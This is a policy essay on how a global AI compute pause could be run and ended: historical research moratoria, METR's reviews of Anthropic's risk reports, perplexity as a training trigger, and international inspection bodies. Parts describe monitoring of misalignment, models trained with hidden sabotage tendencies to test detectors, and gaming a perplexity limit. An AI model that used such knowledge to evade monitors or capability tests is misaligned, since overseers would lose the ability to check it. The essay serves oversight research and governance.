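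The third pause was the longest. On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. A scientific advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House science office issued guidance in January 2017. The health department adopted a review procedure on 19 December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. By then the NIH had exempted 10 of the 21 projects it had stopped.

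Experts never agreed on how dangerous the virus experiments were. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, who had done such experiments, replied that he expected less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. A commissioned study of more than 1,000 pages did not settle the question, so the new procedure had a panel weigh each project separately. The dispute grew again after COVID-19, and in May 2025 President Trump suspended funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

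| Pause | Who wrote the rules | First work resumed | Main rules in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from July 1974 | Scientists at Asilomar, then an NIH committee | After 7 months | After 23 months |
| Reactor licences, from March 1979 | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | After 11 months, at low power | After 15 months |
| Virus research, from October 2014 | A scientific board, the White House and the health department | Within the first months, through exemptions | After 38 months |

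Each of these pauses formally ended with new rules rather than from fatigue alone, but impatience affected the timing, and in every case some work resumed before the main rules were ready. A compute pause would face much stronger pressure, because the owners of idle chips could lose hundreds of millions of dollars a day. The virus pause is the most worrying comparison because its experts disagreed about the size of the danger, as AI researchers do, and needed more than three years to produce rules that did not last.

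### How fast AI standards have moved

The closest existing text to a restart standard is probably the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 participants could comment. They began on 30 September 2024 and published the final text 283 days later, on 10 July 2025, after missing the legal deadline of 2 May. The chapter covers testing, security, outside evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents. However, it lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, which made the code easier to finish. A restart standard could not leave that decision to the company that wants to restart.

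The EU's technical standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants, have taken longer. Companies that follow these detailed specifications are presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed it, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, partly because the standards were not ready. The systems these standards cover are much better understood than a frontier model would be after a restart.

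American companies moved faster, but their commitments are much less detailed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of control: internal safeguards, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the other three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

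The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration agreed on some in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, 124 days after the signing, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold the board committee's first meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

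These steps are useful because a restart would need auditors who already know the companies. But each company writes its own standards, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord sets no consequences for ignoring it. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to the company's leaders. Trump called the accord morally binding, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

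A one-to-two-year compute pause would be long enough to write a standard. A thousand participants took a little over nine months to write the EU code, and a smaller group working from that text could probably finish in three to six months.

### What outside reviewers could confirm

The best evidence on whether anyone could apply such a standard comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has been reviewing developers' safety arguments for more than a year. The first one it reviewed was Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which Anthropic wrote partly as practice for later obligations. In early 2026 METR also ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

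These reviews have caught mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, so an office that checked only the conclusion would have approved a poorly supported argument.

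METR's October review covered the misalignment section of the August *Risk Report*. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

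If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument for its safety weakens as its abilities improve, and frontier training is meant to improve them. A developer applying to restart would therefore need evidence that its safeguards or alignment training work, which is the part of the argument METR found least convincing.

Tests of ability also become less useful as models improve. According to the security blogger, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated: models score so high that the tests no longer distinguish between them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November,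 almost four months later. Such a delay would do little harm during a pause, but once training had restarted, a developer's models could be far past a threshold before reviewers decided whether they had reached it.

### Who judges the evidence

The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. METR has since gained access similar to an employee's. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. That is a fair reason to keep evidence from the public, but a licensing office and any second reviewer would have to see all of it.

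Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself acknowledges the ties and shares a research centre with some AI company employees. The lack of authority is the most important of these problems and the easiest to fix, since a law could give evaluators access that no company could withdraw. More staff would be harder to find, because METR already employs some of the few people who can do this work.

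Government evaluators could have more authority but face pressure from politicians. The US testing centre, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is supposed to be independent within the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff were informally reporting to a White House office. A president who wanted training to restart before an election could use such an arrangement to press for a favourable result. One safeguard would be to require approval from both a government evaluator and a private one, and to let a court review the reasons each gives.

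### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about a much simpler matter than safety, namely how to measure the progress that a limit should restrain. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is four. More precisely, if *pᵢ* is the probability it gives to the correct piece at position *i* in a text of *N* pieces, then

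loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*, and perplexity = e^loss.

Pachocki suggests that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached an agreed milestone. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower numbers are better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text.

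Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because it is a single number and reflects better training methods as well as more chips, whereas a fixed compute threshold becomes weaker as methods improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Regulators who tracked only the number of chips might have missed much of that acceleration.

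However, perplexity does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of ability and GPT-4o scored 127. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) also finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable.

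Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), gives the company's figures and offers to work on shared measures. But Kaplan objects that a perplexity limit would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight models, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as ability at the frontier (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, and blocking improvement in the first stage of training would give those companies more reason to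 improve the later stages.

Gaming of a perplexity limit is harder to measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical, very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would look extremely weak. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the developer's training code and data. Pachocki does not say who would do this. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would help as part of a larger set of limits, provided a reasonable third party enforced it.

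They are probably right, but only about the trigger. Perplexity helps estimate how capable a model might be, but it doesn't measure what the model will try to do. The milestone in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover that, but he doesn't define the milestone. Measuring capability is the easier half of the problem, yet two companies with excellent data and a shared interest in agreement still dispute how to do it. For a first standard, governments could settle the dispute by using several triggers and requiring a licence for any training run that crossed at least one.

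### Developing tests with few chips

Running tests takes little compute. Suppose evaluators give a model a million tasks, the model writes 100,000 words on each, and one chip produces 100 words a second. A thousand chips, or 0.5 percent of the 200,000 left after a 99 percent cut, would finish in about 12 days.

Finding out whether the tests work takes far more effort. One method is to train some models with deliberate faults, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage code, and give them to testers who don't know which models are faulty. The share of faults the testers find is an estimate of the catch rate in the earlier calculation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* already cites experience with deliberately bad training processes as evidence.

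If a round of this work needs 100 such models, and adapting an existing model to make each one takes 1 percent of the compute of a 10^26-operation training run, the round would use as much compute as one full run.

| Chips for the work | Share of chips left after a 99 percent cut | Share after a 90 percent cut | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 percent | 0.5 percent | 290 days |
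| 40,000 | 20 percent | 2 percent | 72 days |
| 100,000 | 50 percent | 5 percent | 29 days |

Researchers would need several rounds, because they would use each round's results to improve the tests. With 40,000 chips, they could complete about five rounds in a year if they needed no time to study the results, and perhaps three in practice. So about a fifth of the remaining compute might be enough after a 99 percent cut, and 2 to 5 percent after a 90 percent cut.

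The main limit on this research is that a pause forbids training stronger models, so researchers can check their tests only on existing ones. More chips would not change that. Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that arise on their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, a test that caught every faulty model during the pause could still miss faults in the first model trained after it.

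The office could reduce this danger by letting developers restart in small steps, much as the nuclear commission began with low-power tests. A first licence might allow only twice the compute of the largest run before the pause, after adjusting for better training methods. Reviewers would then compare the results with the predictions from the tests. METR's October review appeared about two months after Anthropic's report. If each step took a month of training and a similar two months of review, four doublings would take a year.

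## Setting up a permanent international body

Restarting frontier training in small steps could easily continue after a pause ends, and inspectors would have to keep checking chips on both sides throughout. Governments could begin by lending inspectors, but those loans would end and the leaders who agreed to them would leave office. A permanent body would keep the records, train new inspectors and settle disputes for as long as the rules lasted. The closest models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Each made its first inspection more than four years after states signed its founding text.

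### What the body needs before it can act

The draft IAEA statute that negotiators adopted in April 1956 covers subjects ranging from membership and staff to finance, immunities, disputes and withdrawal. That gives a fair idea of how much governments have to settle when they set up a permanent body, and six of the items are essential.

| Requirement | Why the body needs it | The IAEA's version |
|---|---|---|
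| Founding text | It sets the body's powers and the members' duties | A statute, agreed in October 1956 |
| Member states | They provide consent, money and access | 26 ratifications when the statute took effect |
| Budget | Salaries, travel and laboratories cost money every year | $4.1 million for the first programme |
| Governing board with voting rules | Somebody has to approve inspections and decide whether a state has cheated | 23 governors, with a two-thirds vote for the budget |
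| Staff with immunities | Inspectors must be able to report what they find | International staff under a director general |
| Right of access | Inspectors have to get into the building | All relevant places, data and people, but only for items under safeguards |

If inspectors had no immunity, a host government could arrest one who had found something embarrassing, or a company could sue one for stealing trade secrets. AI inspectors would be at high risk of such lawsuits because their job might include reading a company's code.

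Voting rules determine what the body can do about a powerful member. No country has a veto on the IAEA's board. Fischer writes in *History of the IAEA* that governments gave the board almost exclusive control of safeguards. The board appoints inspectors, approves agreements and judges whether a state has broken one. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The annual conference of all members can send the board's budget back but cannot rewrite it.

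### How the IAEA got started

President Eisenhower proposed the agency at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to give it part of their uranium for peaceful use, which would gradually shrink the stocks available for bombs. The Soviet government was dismissive, and in May 1954 the United States announced that it would go ahead anyway. In early 1955, the United States and seven friendly countries, most of them uranium producers, started drafting a statute.

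The Soviet Union agreed to join the talks in July 1955. A group of twelve countries, which now included Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India, rewrote the draft in 51 days in the spring of 1956. That autumn 82 states took about five weeks to approve it with few changes, partly because every amendment needed two thirds of the votes. Seventy states signed the statute on 26 October (Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957), and it entered into force on 29 July 1957.

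The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute entered into force two years and eleven days after the Soviet Union decided to join. If the United States and China decided to create a permanent body on the first day of a two-year pause and worked at the same pace, the body would not exist until eleven days after the pause ended.

The IAEA could not inspect much at first. Delegates from 59 states met in Vienna for three weeks in October 1957, appointed a director general and approved the first programme, as Wedekind recounts in *Years in Review* (1997). But joining the agency only obliged a state to pay its share of the costs. Inspectors could visit only if the state had received nuclear help through the agency or had asked for safeguards. Most buyers found it simpler to deal directly with a supplier, and by the end of 1959 the United States had its own nuclear agreements with 42 countries.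 Nobody was sure how to inspect a nuclear plant either, and one American task force thought a single medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors.

In 1959, a Japanese research reactor became the first facility under IAEA safeguards, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The IAEA's board did not agree on general inspection rules until January 1961. Wedekind dates the first inspection, at a research reactor in Norway, to 1961, while the foundation dates it to 1962.

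A comprehensive system came a decade later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from March 1970, required states without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. An IAEA committee finished a model safeguards agreement in 1971, and Finland was the first to sign an agreement based on it.

Part of the legal basis was a clause that Thailand had proposed in 1956, which let the agency inspect any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. Some delegates had thought the clause naive, because they could not imagine a government asking for inspections. The founding text of an AI body should probably include a similar clause. It would require nothing of reluctant states, and governments would not have to renegotiate the text if attitudes changed.

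### The OPCW's head start

Diplomats in Geneva began serious work on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980 and finished it in September 1992. The convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed within three days. It was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than January 1995. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify only on 31 October 1996, so the convention took effect on 29 April 1997.

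In Paris, the signatories also created a preparatory commission, a temporary organisation that gets a treaty body ready before the treaty binds anyone. Signing a treaty does not oblige a state to admit inspectors, but signatories can agree to pay for an office that hires staff, writes manuals, buys equipment and trains inspectors. When the treaty enters into force, the commission hands everything over to the new body and closes.

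The OPCW's preparatory commission first met in The Hague in February 1993. Its staff drafted inspection manuals and declaration forms, and fitted out a laboratory and equipment store in nearby Rijswijk. They also tested laboratories' reliability by having chemists in different countries analyse the same samples. Once Hungary's ratification had fixed the convention's starting date, the commission could train inspectors on a firm schedule. OPCW inspectors made their first visits in June 1997, a few weeks after the convention took effect.

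The IAEA had a preparatory commission too, but it mainly organised the first conference, programme and budget.

| Stage | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal or talks to agreed text | 2 years 10 months | About 12 years |
| Signature to entry into force | 9 months | 4 years 3 months |
| Entry into force to first inspection | 4 or 5 years | A few weeks |
| Signature to first inspection | About 5 years | About 4 years 5 months |

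The IAEA and the OPCW took almost equally long to get from signature to inspection. The IAEA was delayed because its members argued about the rules after it opened, and the OPCW because its staff had to wait for ratifications. The earliest date the Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect suggests that its drafters expected preparation to take about two years. A deal between the United States and China that took effect on signature would not have to wait for 65 ratifications, as the convention did, so two years is a plausible but tight estimate for building an inspectorate.

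The commission could not solve political problems, and its members left a list of disputed questions for the OPCW's first conference. They also could not make governments ratify the convention. The United States and Russia owned by far the largest stockpiles, but the United States ratified four days before the convention took effect and Russia six months after.

For AI, Washington and Beijing could create a preparatory commission by joint statement long before any pause. Its staff could build the software for the chip register, write an inspection manual, agree on a list of acceptable inspectors and practise inspections on ordinary servers, all without entering a secret site. A preparatory commission can also end up doing the permanent body's work. The one for the nuclear test ban treaty has run the treaty's monitoring network for decades, although the treaty has never entered into force.

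### Asking for too much or too little

The first attempt at an international nuclear body failed. In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspections would not be enough if governments ran their own nuclear plants. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage every plant that could produce bomb material. In June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented this plan to a UN commission and added penalties that no country could veto. Under his version, the United States would keep its bombs until the authority was working.

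The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then set up controls. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Fischer thinks Stalin would never have accepted such a powerful authority, and by then Stalin had already ordered his own bomb. The commission held about 200 meetings without agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Goldschmidt (1977), in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, counts more than ten years from the first ideas for international control to the IAEA's statute.

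The Americans had also turned down a more modest Soviet proposal, made in June 1947, for a system of reports and inspections. Fischer compares it to the system most of the world accepted two decades later, except that it would have covered the superpowers too. The Americans considered it too weak, and they may have been right that a determined state could have cheated, but they ended up with no inspections.

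Governments, by contrast, agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention quickly, partly because they left out inspections. Britain proposed a draft in 1969, states began signing the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Despite the convention, the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).

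Negotiators tried from 1995 to 2001 to add an inspectorate to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the resulting proposal, partly because inspections might have exposed companies' secrets, an objection AI companies would raise too. The convention still has no inspectors, only a support unit of a few people who collect voluntary reports and organise meetings.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, observes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. He recommends building an incomplete system for AI first, with legal powers that let governments close the gaps quickly when they want to. The nuclear record supports him, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which he does not cover, shows that a treaty that starts weak can stay weak. The IAEA at least began with a board, a staff and a right of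 access that governments could extend, yet only Iraq's near success in building a bomb persuaded them to strengthen inspections greatly. An AI body should therefore have inspectors from the start, even if they can visit only a few sites.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the most detailed founding text for an AI body. The agreement would be stricter than a compute pause because its halt in AI development could last for decades, but milder because most chips could keep running existing models under supervision. A body of this kind could therefore take over from a pause as chips were turned back on.

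The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its executive council. Every council decision would need both countries' votes. A technical body would track chips, check how they were used and monitor restrictions on research, and either country could veto its decisions. The veto would remove the feature of the Baruch Plan that Moscow found most objectionable, but it would also let either country block inspections of its own sites. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change some limits, such as those on training, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. The council's members would fund the regular budget.

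The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth the size of the large run in the earlier examples. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission. For runs in between, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. Each country could therefore block most of the other's projects in this range, unless the technical body had exempted them, for example as medical technology.

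Every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building. The researchers estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level, so a hobbyist or small company with an unmonitored cluster could hardly reach it by accident. Larger clusters could reach it much sooner, and inspectors would start with those.

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time needed to reach 10^24 operations | Target for registering such clusters |
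|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The targets are sensible because inspectors would find each cluster at about the time it could finish a forbidden run started on day 1. But the day 1 target is realistic only if governments have already located the large clusters, as the researchers assume. The timetable also contradicts the main text of the agreement, which requires states to register every cluster above 16 H100s within 120 days. Negotiators would have to choose one deadline, and two years is more believable for the smallest clusters.

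### Which stages could fit into two years

The researchers also describe six stages leading from today to the full agreement and beyond. They present the stages as one possible path and give no dates. The last column below is a rough estimate for two governments that have just agreed to a pause.

| Stage | Main steps | Could it fit into two years? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First transparency | A joint declaration, early chip tracking and research on verification | Yes, within about 3 months |
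| 2. Better communication | Secure channels, confidential lists of data centres and notice of large training runs | Yes, within about 6 months |
| 3. Limits and trials | Negotiation of the limits and tests of ways to monitor chips | Probably, by about month 14 |
| 4. The full agreement | The technical body, moving chips into monitored buildings, and inspections | By about month 24 between the two states, but not worldwide |
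| 5. Preparing for superintelligence | Research on controlling it and on its effects on society | No |
| 6. Building it safely | Use of the solutions from stage 5 | No |

Governments could complete the first two stages before a pause. These stages include the incident channel and dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. The estimate for stage 3 assumes that engineers can install the first monitoring devices in a working data centre by month 14. Stage 4 also depends on those devices.

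A sudden pause would also disrupt the order of the stages. Under the staged plan, governments build trust by making small sacrifices before they accept larger ones. In a pause, they would make the largest sacrifice first. They would have to set up the channels and exchange lists within weeks, while each was still unsure whether the other had switched off its chips.

### Two states first, or everyone from the start

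The United States and China could create a body by themselves and let other countries join later, as in the draft agreement. Or they could negotiate a treaty open to every country from the start, as diplomats did for chemical weapons.

A treaty between two states would almost certainly enter into force faster than one that needs many. Suppose each state has an independent 90 percent chance of ratifying within a year. A treaty that needs two particular states then has an 81 percent chance of entering into force in that time. The chance falls to 28 percent if it needs twelve, and to about 1 percent if it needs 44, as the nuclear test ban does. Negotiators can reduce this problem by naming fewer states. The IAEA's statute needed 18 ratifications, but only three had to come from a list of five leading nuclear countries.

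An agreement between two states also needs less of an institution. Under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, each side's own agency inspected the other side, and a joint commission of diplomats, officers and technicians settled disputes by consensus. But such a commission stops working when one side stays away. According to Wasil and colleagues, the New START commission had not met since October 2021 when the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty in January 2023.

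Argentina and Brazil created something between a commission and a universal body. In July 1991, after several years of visiting each other's nuclear sites, they agreed to set up a small joint agency in which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. The agency began work in 1992, and an agreement that brought in the IAEA took effect in March 1994. This is an encouraging precedent for starting with two states, although neither country had nuclear weapons, so each had less to lose than the United States or China would in AI.

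The weakness of a two-state body is that it would not cover chips outside the United States and China. If the world has 20 million AI chips, about 16.4 million are in those two countries and 3.6 million are elsewhere. A 99 percent cut in the two countries would leave them with 164,000 running chips, and the rest of the world would have 22 times as many. The researchers who wrote the draft agreement think that if nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, about the length of the pause. The US government has some control over chips abroad because American companies own many of them. Host governments would still have to agree to inspections, but a dozen or so countries probably host most of those chips.

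A council of two would also struggle to look legitimate. In 1956 several developing countries likened the IAEA's safeguards to neo-colonialism, and the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha objected that "23 gentlemen in Vienna" would dominate the states they helped. Governments with no vote would have a stronger complaint. The draft agreement offers countries that join access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and cuts off the chip supply of those that stay out. The IAEA and the OPCW are good precedents for offering access, because both attract members by helping them with peaceful technology.

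Even a body meant to include every country may leave out an important one. The United States and its supporters kept Beijing from representing China in the IAEA until 1971, and China did not join until 1984. Taiwan would be the hardest case for AI, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing would not accept it as a separate state in a treaty. The researchers suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA. Taiwan is not a member, but the agency inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States.

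For a pause of one or two years, starting with two states is better, as long as the founding text includes rules for how others can join and gain a vote. India devised a good formula for the IAEA's board in 1956. The formula reserved seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and in each region, without naming them, so the membership could change as countries advanced. An AI body could similarly offer a council seat to any country that hosts more than, say, 2 percent of the world's AI compute and accepts inspections.

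Consensus would become harder to reach with every new member, so the voting rule should change as the council grows, at least for inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of a suspected site in another member state. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop it only if 31 members vote against it within 12 hours. A two-member council could never block an inspection under such a rule, because the country requesting it would not vote against it. Until more countries joined, each side could make a fixed number of short-notice visits a year without a vote, as the Americans and Soviets could under the INF Treaty.

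## Keeping the pause in force until its replacement works

Monitoring devices would not cover every running data centre, and a permanent body could not take over, until near the end of a two-year pause. Until then, governments would have to keep most chips off while the reasons to switch them on grew stronger.

The most obvious reason is money. By the earlier figures, owners of idle chips could lose about $370 million a day, and many would still be paying for the chips. The largest AI companies are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), so their lenders and shareholders would push for a restart too. Public attention would probably also fade, because voters would feel the costs every month but never see the accidents the pause prevented.

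The temptation to cheat may also grow. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to calculate how fast.

### Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which is called diffusion. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks. If only the leader stops, the follower has to close the last of the gap mostly through its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

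If both countries agree to pause and the follower secretly resumes, the time the leader has to find out and respond (the response window) is 12 months minus the time it needs to restart its own programme. Gan assumes that the compute installed in both countries doubles every six months during the pause, and that research speeds up with the square root of compute. A secret programme that starts later therefore runs faster, even though the gap in ability has not changed. The window falls to 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two.

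Each government compares four outcomes, to which Gan gives illustrative values.

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whether or not the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. With monitoring, the rival may discover cheating in time to restart its own work, which leaves the cheater with 1.0 instead of 3.2.

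Let *m* be the rate at which monitors discover a secret programme, in discoveries per month, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of discovery within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay if

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* = 0.383 / *w*.

Monitoring also lowers the value of cooperation to each country by 27*m*, in the same units as the values above. Before that reduction, cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

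| Month of the pause | Response window | Average time to discovery needed to deter cheating | Cost of that monitoring | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 31 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | 1.80 | No |

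The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and the agreement could last until month 31.8 of the 36-month pause in the example. By then the follower could no longer catch up before the planned restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries could not reach a deal at all.

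This deterrence is weak because, at the minimum level of monitoring, the leader discovers a secret programme in time in only 32 percent of cases. That is enough in the model because governments weigh average results, but a government that feared permanent defeat would want much better odds. Limiting a cheat's chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require monitoring that costs about 5.2, more than three times the gain from cooperating.

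### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and strategic control, and month 18.9 is not a forecast. The table shows how far the date moves when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the deal works |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
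| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of control after a race, instead of 50 | 10.8 |
| More compute also speeds up a secret advance by the leader | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

In the last case, the follower catches up in 4.4 months. Two countries this evenly matched could still make a deal if monitoring cost half as much. The original example probably fits the United States and China better, because the United States has a large lead in chips.

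In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At those odds, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the deal works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Gan also has to assume that overtaking the leader is valuable in itself. In his example, a follower that cheats from the first day of the 36-month pause overtakes the leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6, so a follower that cares only about finishing first would gain nothing by cheating.

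A pause of one or two years should be safer than the 36-month pause in the example, because a follower that cheats needs time to catch up before the restart. In a one-year pause, a follower that cheated from the first day would not catch up until the last day. In a two-year pause, it would have to start cheating by about month 16, when the window is still longer than 6.89 months. So on Gan's main assumptions, a two-year pause with a firm end date would never reach the point where cooperation fails. A slow restart, or a leader that might also cheat, could still break the deal around the end of the first year.

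If governments extended the pause by a year at month 24, however, the window would be 5.74 months, and the cheat would have time to use it. Yet governments would need an extension precisely when the new institutions were late.

### If compute is cut

The window in Gan's model shrinks only because compute keeps growing, whereas a compute pause would switch most of it off. A simpler version of his formula gives a rough idea of the difference. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is

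*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. In Gan's example *δ* is 0.106 and *u* is about 4.4.

| Compute available to the secret programme | Speed of its own research | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| As much as before the pause, with no growth | 100 percent | about 16 months |
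| 10 percent | 32 percent | about 25 months |
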